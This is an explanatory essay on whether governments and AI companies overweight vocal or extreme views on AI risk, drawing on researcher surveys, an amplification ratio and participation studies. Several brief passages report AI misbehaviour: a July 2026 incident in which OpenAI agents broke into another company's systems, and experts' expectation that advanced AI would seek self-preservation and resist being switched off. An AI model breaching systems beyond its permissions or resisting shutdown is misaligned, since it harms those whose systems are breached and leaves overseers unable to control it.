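# Whether Governments and AI Companies Give Too Much Weight to the Most Vocal Positions on AI Risk

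## What does it mean to give a vocal position too much weight?

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have to judge how dangerous AI is while much of the evidence is still missing, so they ask others what they think. The dangers people name range from fraud, lost jobs and biased decisions to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Most people never give their views, while some give them often and at length.

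Critics say this leaves decision makers with a lopsided picture, but they object to different things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices". *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to "extreme positions, both optimistic and pessimistic". In advice quoted in *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns governments against letting "vocal vested interests" dominate. A debate could have any one of these problems without the other two.

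### Four channels

In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal or a list of questions and anyone may reply. US law requires agencies to give notice of proposed rules and let the public offer "data, views, or arguments", according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure.

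Lawmakers or their staff pick the witnesses who testify at legislative hearings. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy work in US states, found that committee reports encouraged public involvement, but the drafting often excluded important stakeholders.

An advisory panel is a small group that officials appoint to counsel them over months or years. One example is the US president's council of science and technology advisers, which the White House adviser David Sacks co-chairs.

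The last channel is debate within AI companies, where executives, safety teams and other staff argue over what to train and release. Outsiders see little of this debate, but some of it became public in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. Signing such a letter does not give employees a vote on what their companies release.

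The channels differ in who decides whose views are heard. People choose for themselves whether to respond to a consultation, officials choose witnesses and panellists, and inside a company it depends a good deal on rank.

### The main positions on AI risk

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would develop goals its makers never intended if built with today's methods, and would almost certainly end human life. Soares claims much more confidence about the outcome than about how it would happen, just as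 someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. He does not think the outcome is inevitable, and wants nations to treat such a system at least as seriously as nuclear weapons.

Others regard the risk as serious but manageable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk "very small". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. But he does want companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up with AI's capabilities.

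A third camp gives priority to the harms AI does now. The researcher Timnit Gebru calls claims of existential risk overblown. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses technology executives of marketing faulty products as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and escape liability under existing law. Lennard (2026) similarly argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that data centres and AI in warfare are overlooked when the only choices offered are apocalypse and redemption. People in this camp can still take long-term danger seriously. Loi and colleagues say that AlgorithmWatch does, but they object to the outsized attention that "superintelligence" receives.

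Finally, some hold that people overstate the risk, a view that suits those who want faster development. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." In a Bloomberg interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), Sacks opposed an industry-wide slowdown but backed transparency standards and audits by truly independent auditors.

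These positions do not fit well on a single scale from alarmed to dismissive. Gebru dismisses extinction risk but is alarmed about almost everything else. She and Sacks agree on little, yet both suspect AI companies of using fear for their own ends, and both want existing liability law to apply to those companies. Labels add to the problem, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, because "doomer" and "accelerationist" have turned into name-calling. A single scale is still useful for counting positions if its users state which question it measures.

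### Vocal, extreme, influential, mistaken

A position is vocal if its holders speak, write or testify more often than their share of the relevant group would predict. This is different from having famous holders. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows that the post drew 169 million views. The view count measures one person's reach, not how many of Coxon's colleagues agreed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that many people in the field shared such worries privately (VentureBeat, *AI doom AI boom and the possible destruction of humanity*). If Hendrycks was right, the position had famous spokespeople but most of its holders were silent, so it may not have been vocal.

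An extreme position lies near one end of the range of opinion, and that range changes over time. Slowing AI development, for example, is no longer an extreme position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were asking for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

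Influence means affecting what decision makers do. A petition with a thousand signatures may not change their decisions at all, and a co-chair of a presidential council can have a lot of influence without signing one.

Whether a position is mistaken depends on the facts, not on how many people hold it. A forecast that only 5% of a field accepts can come true despite the consensus against it. People arguing about AI risk tend to move from "they are loud" to "they are a fringe" to "they are wrong" as if each claim followed from the one before, but each needs its own evidence.

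### Too much, compared with whom?

Saying that a view gets too much weight assumes a proper weight, and determining that weight requires a reference group, the people whose spread of views the process should reflect. One possible group is AI researchers, because they know the technology. Another is the people AI affects, because they bear the consequences. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's national AI strategy, names teachers, learners, parents, rural communities and disability advocates among those who should help shape policy on AI in schools. A third possible group is all citizens, on the democratic principle that everyone lives under the rules.

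The choice of comparison group can determine whether a position seems overrepresented or underrepresented. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, against 28% of the British public in a separate official survey. If 20% of replies to a hypothetical consultation took that view, the share would be more than twice that among researchers but about 30% lower than that among the public.

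Even expert opinion depends on who counts as an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing how the others answered. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of those who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe and two people came from Africa. Nine participants worked at a frontier AI company. People who spend years on AI risk probably worry about it more than the average AI researcher does, so this panel and a general survey of the field would give different baselines, and either could reasonably be called expert opinion. Surveys are also an imperfect baseline because respondents choose whether to answer. O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses.

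### The amplification ratio

Choosing a reference group makes the distortion measurable. The amplification ratio of a view is its share of what decision makers hear, divided by its share of the reference group. A ratio of 1 means the view is represented in proportion to its support in the group, above 1 means it is overrepresented, and below 1 means it is underrepresented.

Suppose that out of 1,000 experts, 50 hold the most alarmed view, 50 hold the most dismissive, and 900 hold something in between. A government asks for comments, and 40% of the experts at each extreme reply, compared with 4% of those in the middle. The two extremes then make up about 53% of the replies, though they are only 10% of the experts.

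| View | Experts | Share of experts | Replies | Share of replies | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alarmed | 50 | 5% | 20 | 26% | 5.3 |
| Middle | 900 | 90% | 36 | 47% | 0.53 |
| Most dismissive | 50 | 5% | 20 | 26% | 5.3 |

In this example, people with strong views replied more often, so a group that makes up nine-tenths of the experts accounted for less than half of the record. This happened even though nobody lied, organised a campaign or had special access.

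Amplification comes from a gap in response rates, since the ratio equals the response rate among a view's holders divided by the response rate of the whole group. Here 40% of the view's holders replied, compared with 7.6% of all experts (76 of 1,000), which gives a ratio of 5.3. The ratio also has a ceiling, because no view can make up more than 100% of the record. The maximum is 20 for a view with 5% support and about 1.11 for a view with 90% support.

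The effect of this distortion on a decision depends on how officials read the replies. If the alarmed view is scored as +1, the middle as 0 and the dismissive view as −1, the average is zero among both the experts and the replies, so an official who looks only at the average is not misled. An official who wants to know whether experts agree would see far more division than exists, because the two ends make up 10% of the experts but 53% of the replies. If the dismissive experts reply at only 4%, like the middle, the average is distorted too. There are then 20 alarmed replies, 36 from the middle and 2 dismissive ones, and the average is +0.31.

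### Being heard and being followed

The ratio describes only what reaches decision makers. Uptake, the extent to which a decision follows what people said, can cancel or reverse amplification.

The way officials count form letters can change how much weight each extreme gets. If 19 of the 20 replies from each extreme are copies of one letter, and officials count the copies as a single submission, each extreme has two entries out of 40, or 5%, equal to its share of the experts. If all 20 are copies, each extreme has one entry out of 38, or 2.6%, so officials give it about half its proportional weight.

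US agencies have official grounds for such discounting. The federal comment website says that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters, advice that The Regulatory Review's *Preventing Mass Comment Wars* (2021) quotes with approval. Agencies seem to follow this advice in practice. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency responded to the vast majority, but its rules showed little consistent relation to what the campaigns had asked for. That study covers only environmental rules, and the wider evidence is thin. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, notes that scholars had yet to test whether greater public pressure makes a coalition's lobbying more successful.

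The official advice also affects how to read the ratio. If a consultation exists to collect arguments, a rare view with strong evidence deserves more than its numerical share, so a ratio above 1 may not be a fault. The number of people who hold a view matters much more if the purpose is to learn what people want. The law's phrase "data, views, or arguments" covers both purposes. Mendelson (2021), in *Comment from Senior Fellow Nina A. Mendelson*, accordingly calls comments from ordinary individuals relevant, useful and even important to many rules, rather than treating lay opinion as noise.

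Some consultations promise the public little influence. The International Association for Public Participation ranks participation on a scale that runs from inform through consult, involve and collaborate to empower, and the organiser promises to "implement what you decide" only at the last step. Aaronson and Moreno applied the scale to AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, and concluded that officials did not appear responsive even to the few people who took part. If comments have no effect on a decision, a lopsided set of them cannot distort it, though officials can still cite them as proof that they consulted the public.

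Attention from powerful people doesn't guarantee influence on policy either. A congressman held up the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the chambers of Congress in January 2026, according to an anniversary post of the same title (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026). Eight months later, Olson (2026) argued in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that a quick pause was still improbable because few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

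Amodei's proposals had a more mixed reception. In September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that rival companies could lawfully agree to slow down, and Sacks dismissed the request within days as a kind of bargaining. Amodei also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the proposals influenced the accord. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Amodei gives this event as a main reason for the proposals, and it may have moved the White House to act regardless of what Amodei wrote.

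## What do AI experts think about risk when many of them are asked?

Calculating an amplification ratio requires knowing how many people in the reference group hold a view. The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on this. In one, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, at least half put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more. People can therefore cite the first survey to call the alarmed position a fringe view, or the second to deny that it is one.

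### The two largest surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran for a month from 20 June 2024. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two are about equal.

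The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. No worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks AI researchers for probabilities. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each respondent got one of three questions at random, to test whether the wording mattered.

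| Outcome whose probability respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any means, although losing control is just one of those means and so cannot be more likely than all of them together.

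Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question by dividing 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", was again 5%. Of those who answered, 38% put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more, and one in ten put it at 25% or more. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

### Why both results can be true

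UCL's question records only each person's biggest worry, whereas AI Impacts' questions measure how likely people think one particular outcome is. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe but is almost sure that fake videos will mislead voters can name the videos as their biggest worry. The AI Impacts respondents had much the same everyday concerns as UCL's. Of eleven scenarios, they were most concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

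Every worry looks rare in the UCL survey because respondents could name only one. Only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% named privacy, but it would be odd to conclude that researchers dismiss either. The categories also split up related fears. "Alignment and control", which covers whether AI systems will act on human values and stay under human control, drew 4.0%, and disempowerment drew 1.0%. Adding both to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about alignment or control. Karanam still thinks such fears are a small part of what concerns researchers.

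If people weighed each danger by its severity as well as its likelihood, a 5% chance of extinction would outrank nearly everything else on UCL's list, but it did not. Perhaps many researchers consider extinction too remote to worry about now. The AI Impacts survey offers some support for this, since its respondents mostly called alignment an important problem but did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. People who answered "5%" may also not have held that belief very firmly. Neither survey shows which explanation is right.

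Whether a view appears amplified can depend on which of the two surveys is used for comparison. Suppose that 30% of the submissions to a government inquiry raise existential risk. The amplification ratio is almost 9 when compared with the 3.4% in the UCL survey. It is only 0.6 to 0.8, which means the view is underrepresented, when compared with the 38% to 51% of AI Impacts respondents who put the chance of an extinction-like outcome at 10% or more. The UCL comparison is fair if the submissions call existential risk the most important problem, but the AI Impacts comparison is closer if they only say that the danger is real and needs attention.

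### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts framed its survey in ways that undermine the findings. In their view, asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Several researchers made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey but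 later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Some critics also worried that AI Impacts had received funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

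Refusals like Dietterich's can bias a survey. If sceptics decline to take part because they dislike the questions, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers at the extinction questions. Grace also separated out respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined to spread alarm.

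This is good evidence that worried researchers did not respond in disproportionate numbers, but weaker evidence about sceptics who never replied. AI Impacts thinks there are few of them, though of the twelve people who explained in 2024 why they declined, two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. A rough calculation suggests that a fair number of refusals could leave the median unchanged. If a tenth of non-respondents were sceptics who would have answered zero, and the rest resembled the respondents, the true median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which according to Grace is still 5%.

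Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, against 15% for AI Impacts, and for excluding a fifth of its completed questionnaires. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 4% includes only the responses UCL analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer. UCL's 7.6% figure, which includes everyone who started, is the closer match. O'Donovan and colleagues used only completed surveys with recorded consent, and they acknowledge that the people who chose to respond probably do not represent the field perfectly. In both surveys, most of the invited researchers did not respond.

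Small changes in how a question is worded can matter more than any of this. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates lowered their estimates of existential risk from AI almost a millionfold after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that the AI Impacts median of 5% hides such tiny numbers, since someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would have typed 0% or 1%. But Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. The 5% suggests that many researchers consider the danger real, but it is poor evidence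 of how large the danger is.

### How much depends on who answers

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, not just AI, so it does not match AI Impacts' questions exactly. Still, at least half of these leaders gave a figure of 25% or more, compared with one in ten of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' broad question. A government that appointed its advisers from this group would hear that view about five times as often as one that appointed them from those researchers.

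We would expect a high median from people who chose this career, but their choice of career does not show that they are wrong. They may also have studied the question longer than anyone else.

An audience can differ from the field even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using an adapted version of AI Impacts' first question. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the figure for AI researchers. The paper attributes the difference mainly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

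### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to try to learn why they differ, asking about their beliefs as well as their level of concern. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can simply switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate catastrophic risk. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

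The tool view was more common among people who did not know the literature on AI safety. Among those familiar with research on how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from considered disagreement.

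The data fit that explanation but do not establish it. Worried people have more reason to read about safety, so their concern may have come before their knowledge. Some of the correlations are also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also had participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and their views hardly changed. One excerpt is a weak test of what a real education in the subject might do, but the result does not support the hope that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

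The sample was also small. It included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

### Forecasts from 2026

The most recent large set of expert estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a standing group of specialists new questions in waves. LEAP defines "expert" more broadly than the surveys of AI researchers do. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts in that wave included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

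*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the ninth wave of a survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%. A single plane crash could meet this threshold. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

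The panel also considered a far worse event, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The forecasts depended on how fast AI advances up to 2030. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before so many people died.

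These numbers do not show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2023, because the surveys asked about different outcomes. The AI Impacts question covers a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths, which LEAP's question does not. LEAP's question covers a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity, which would not be extinction.

Definitions make an even bigger difference in the Delphi study of 272 experts described earlier. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). LEAP's experts gave their catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress. But the Delphi study counted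 any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while LEAP's threshold was a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. Estimates of the chance of an "AI catastrophe" can therefore differ twentyfold even when the experts agree about the risks.

### A moderate majority, two camps or a wide spread?

Whether most AI experts take a moderate view depends on the question. Grace and colleagues found a moderate majority on the speed of AI development in 2023. About 80% of respondents preferred the current pace or a somewhat faster or slower one, while 5% wanted much slower progress and 16% much faster.

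Researchers disagreed about the probability of disaster. In answer to AI Impacts' broad question, 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, 20% put it between 5% and 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or higher. It is accurate to say both that most of these experts expect AI to turn out well and that most see at least a 5% chance of disaster.

Field's two bundles of beliefs don't necessarily mean that experts form two camps, because beliefs can go together even if most people hold them only mildly. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risk, the standard deviation of the answers was 1.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. It would have been 2 if half the experts had chosen 1 and the other half 5. The experts were therefore not split between the two ends, though they could still be divided between people who mildly agree and people who mildly disagree. The sharpest contrast was between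 professions. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on this statement, a clear rejection, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who found the usual warnings exaggerated.

Much of the uncertainty comes from individual experts being unsure themselves. In AI Impacts' survey, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. The panel's questions covered AI progress generally, not just its dangers.

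This evidence fits a wide spread of unsure people better than it fits two camps. The spread is also lopsided. Field contrasts the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. LeCun's estimate is much closer to the typical researcher's, but the remaining difference matters more for policy than its size suggests, because a 5% chance of losing everything would justify precautions that a zero chance would not.

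### Experts and the public

AI researchers are far more enthusiastic about the technology than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. The two groups were much closer on harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top. The comparison is approximate because the researchers came from 92 countries, while the public survey covered only Britain.

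The UCL paper also summarises a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which grouped people by how they perceive risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists (41%) was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Scientists were also more likely than the public to be simply positive (21% against 4%) and less likely to be sceptical (10% against 25%). A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts likewise found that experts were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

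The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave the major harm event only a 35% chance, while experts gave it 62%, even though the public takes a darker view of AI overall. The ambivalence Bao found among scientists helps explain this. A person who thinks AI is very powerful may expect both great benefits and serious accidents, while someone who doubts it is very useful may expect neither.

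American opinion in autumn 2026 leaned towards caution. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another poll, taken after warnings from industry figures. But according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans "want to slow development but not stop it".

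### How old the evidence is

The two largest surveys predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts collected its answers in autumn 2023 and UCL in mid-2024. Field's survey dates from 2025 at the latest. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The safety leaders' survey and LEAP's ninth wave are from 2026, but neither used a broad sample of AI researchers.

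It is hard to guess how far the older results have shifted, because researchers can evidently change their minds about how soon powerful AI will come without changing their view of how dangerous it is. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%.

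Their preferences about speed may have changed more. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the rise from 35% to more than half suggests a shift but doesn't establish one. But an official who still relied on the 2023 figure could mistake a view now held by most researchers for that of a vocal minority.

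## Why do people with strong views speak up more often?

In the imaginary consultation described earlier, people at the two extremes were ten times as likely to reply as people in the middle. No single cause needs to be that strong, because a view passes through several stages before it reaches a decision maker, and the advantages at each stage multiply. Suppose people with extreme views are twice as likely as others to want to speak, twice as likely to get the chance, and twice as likely to then say what they really think. Officials are then eight times as likely to hear from any one of them, and if they make up 10% of the field, they supply 47% of what officials hear.

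Social scientists have studied most of these stages, but far more often in town meetings, student halls and US rulemaking than in debates about AI. Applying their findings to AI risk usually means inferring from other fields.

### Who finds it worth the effort

Speaking up takes time, and most people who do it get little in return. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) adapts a formula from voting research to describe the choice. A person attends a public meeting when B + D > C. B is the expected benefit, which depends on how much is at stake and how likely a comment is to change anything. D is the satisfaction of having a say, and C is what attending requires in time, travel and childcare. Someone with mild views has a small B and a small D, so they stay home even when attending is fairly easy.

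*Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that this skews opinion. It uses the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017 to study what 3,123 people said about proposals to build more than one home. 63% of the comments opposed the housing and 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places voted to keep a state law that promotes affordable housing. If the referendum measures local opinion, support for housing had an amplification ratio of about 0.26 and opposition a ratio of about 1.4.

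Einstein and colleagues attribute the gap to who gains and who loses from new housing. The neighbours of a new block of flats bear the traffic and noise, and they know about the plan. Slightly cheaper housing benefits each person only a little, and many of the people who would move in live in another town. The speakers were also eight years older than other voters on average, and more of them were men, but this does not account for their opposition, because age and sex did not predict which speakers opposed housing.

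The referendum is an imperfect baseline, though. Einstein and colleagues recognise that a voter can favour affordable housing in general and still oppose a development next door. Some of the gap therefore comes from comparing answers to two different questions.

The later Californian study replicates only part of the Boston result. Martin and Venugopal transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. Speakers were again older than registered voters, more often male and somewhat more likely to own a home. They were also more often white and non-Hispanic (62%, compared with 46% of voters). But their comments on land use slightly favoured development, averaging 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The data count developers and their representatives as members of the public, which raises the average, so it neither confirms nor refutes the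 Boston finding about opinions.

Making participation easier did little to correct the skew. When Californian cities stopped letting people comment remotely after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Easier participation brings in more people, but they may be much like those who already took part if people with mild views still have little reason to come.

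The most direct evidence of self-selection on AI risk is the Harvard event, whose audience was far more worried than AI researchers are. In contrast, the AI Impacts survey used a vague invitation and paid respondents, which gave people with mild views a reason to answer too, and worried researchers do not seem to have responded in disproportionate numbers. How much self-selection skews who takes part therefore seems to depend on what the organiser announces and offers.

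### When an organisation pays the cost

Few people who care moderately about a regulation will write forty pages about it, but a trade association can, because its members share the cost of a lawyer. This favours positions backed by money and staff, which are not necessarily extreme.

Yackee and Yackee examined more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that influence grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found a similar pattern when the White House budget office reviews rules before they take effect. Across more than 1,500 regulations, changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This is a correlation, and businesses may prefer to lobby on rules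 that officials are already willing to change.

Both studies measure influence, whereas Einstein and colleagues measured who spoke. Together with the finding that mass letter campaigns rarely influenced the Environmental Protection Agency, they suggest that the number of comments alone has little effect on US rulemaking, possibly because companies send technical detail that officials can use.

Other evidence gives less support to the idea that business always wins. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that when policy historians credit interest groups with a significant change, they often name advocacy groups rather than businesses, even though businesses are far more numerous. The number of lobbyists has also risen dramatically, but the influence historians report has not increased. According to Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political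 scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of diverse organisations. These results can all be true, because influencing the wording of a regulation is different from winning a landmark change of policy, and the evidence for business influence is strongest for the wording of regulations.

None of this research is about AI. If its findings apply to AI too, AI companies and funded campaign groups should have an advantage over researchers. Researchers' worries varied widely in the UCL survey, so an organisation would have no obvious message to put forward on their behalf.

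### Whom organisers invite

An organiser filling four seats on a panel will probably think first of familiar names, and may want a clear disagreement on stage. Suppose the organiser picks one person from each end of the debate and two from the middle. If each extreme makes up 5% of the field, each gets 25% of the panel, an amplification ratio of 5. This would happen even if every expert were equally eager to speak.

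Panels of this kind can be useful because opponents show an audience the range of arguments, but they are a poor guide to how many people hold each view. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) makes this complaint about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It lists invited talks and panel discussions among the ways researchers learn what their colleagues think, and warns that all of these channels are biased, for example because they amplify people who are already prominent or controversial.

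Michael and colleagues cited bias in who is invited onto panels as a reason for running their survey, but they did not measure that bias. Measuring it would require comparing the views of panelists, and of witnesses at hearings on AI, with those of the field as a whole. Until someone does this, selective invitation is a plausible cause of distortion, but the size of its effect is unknown.

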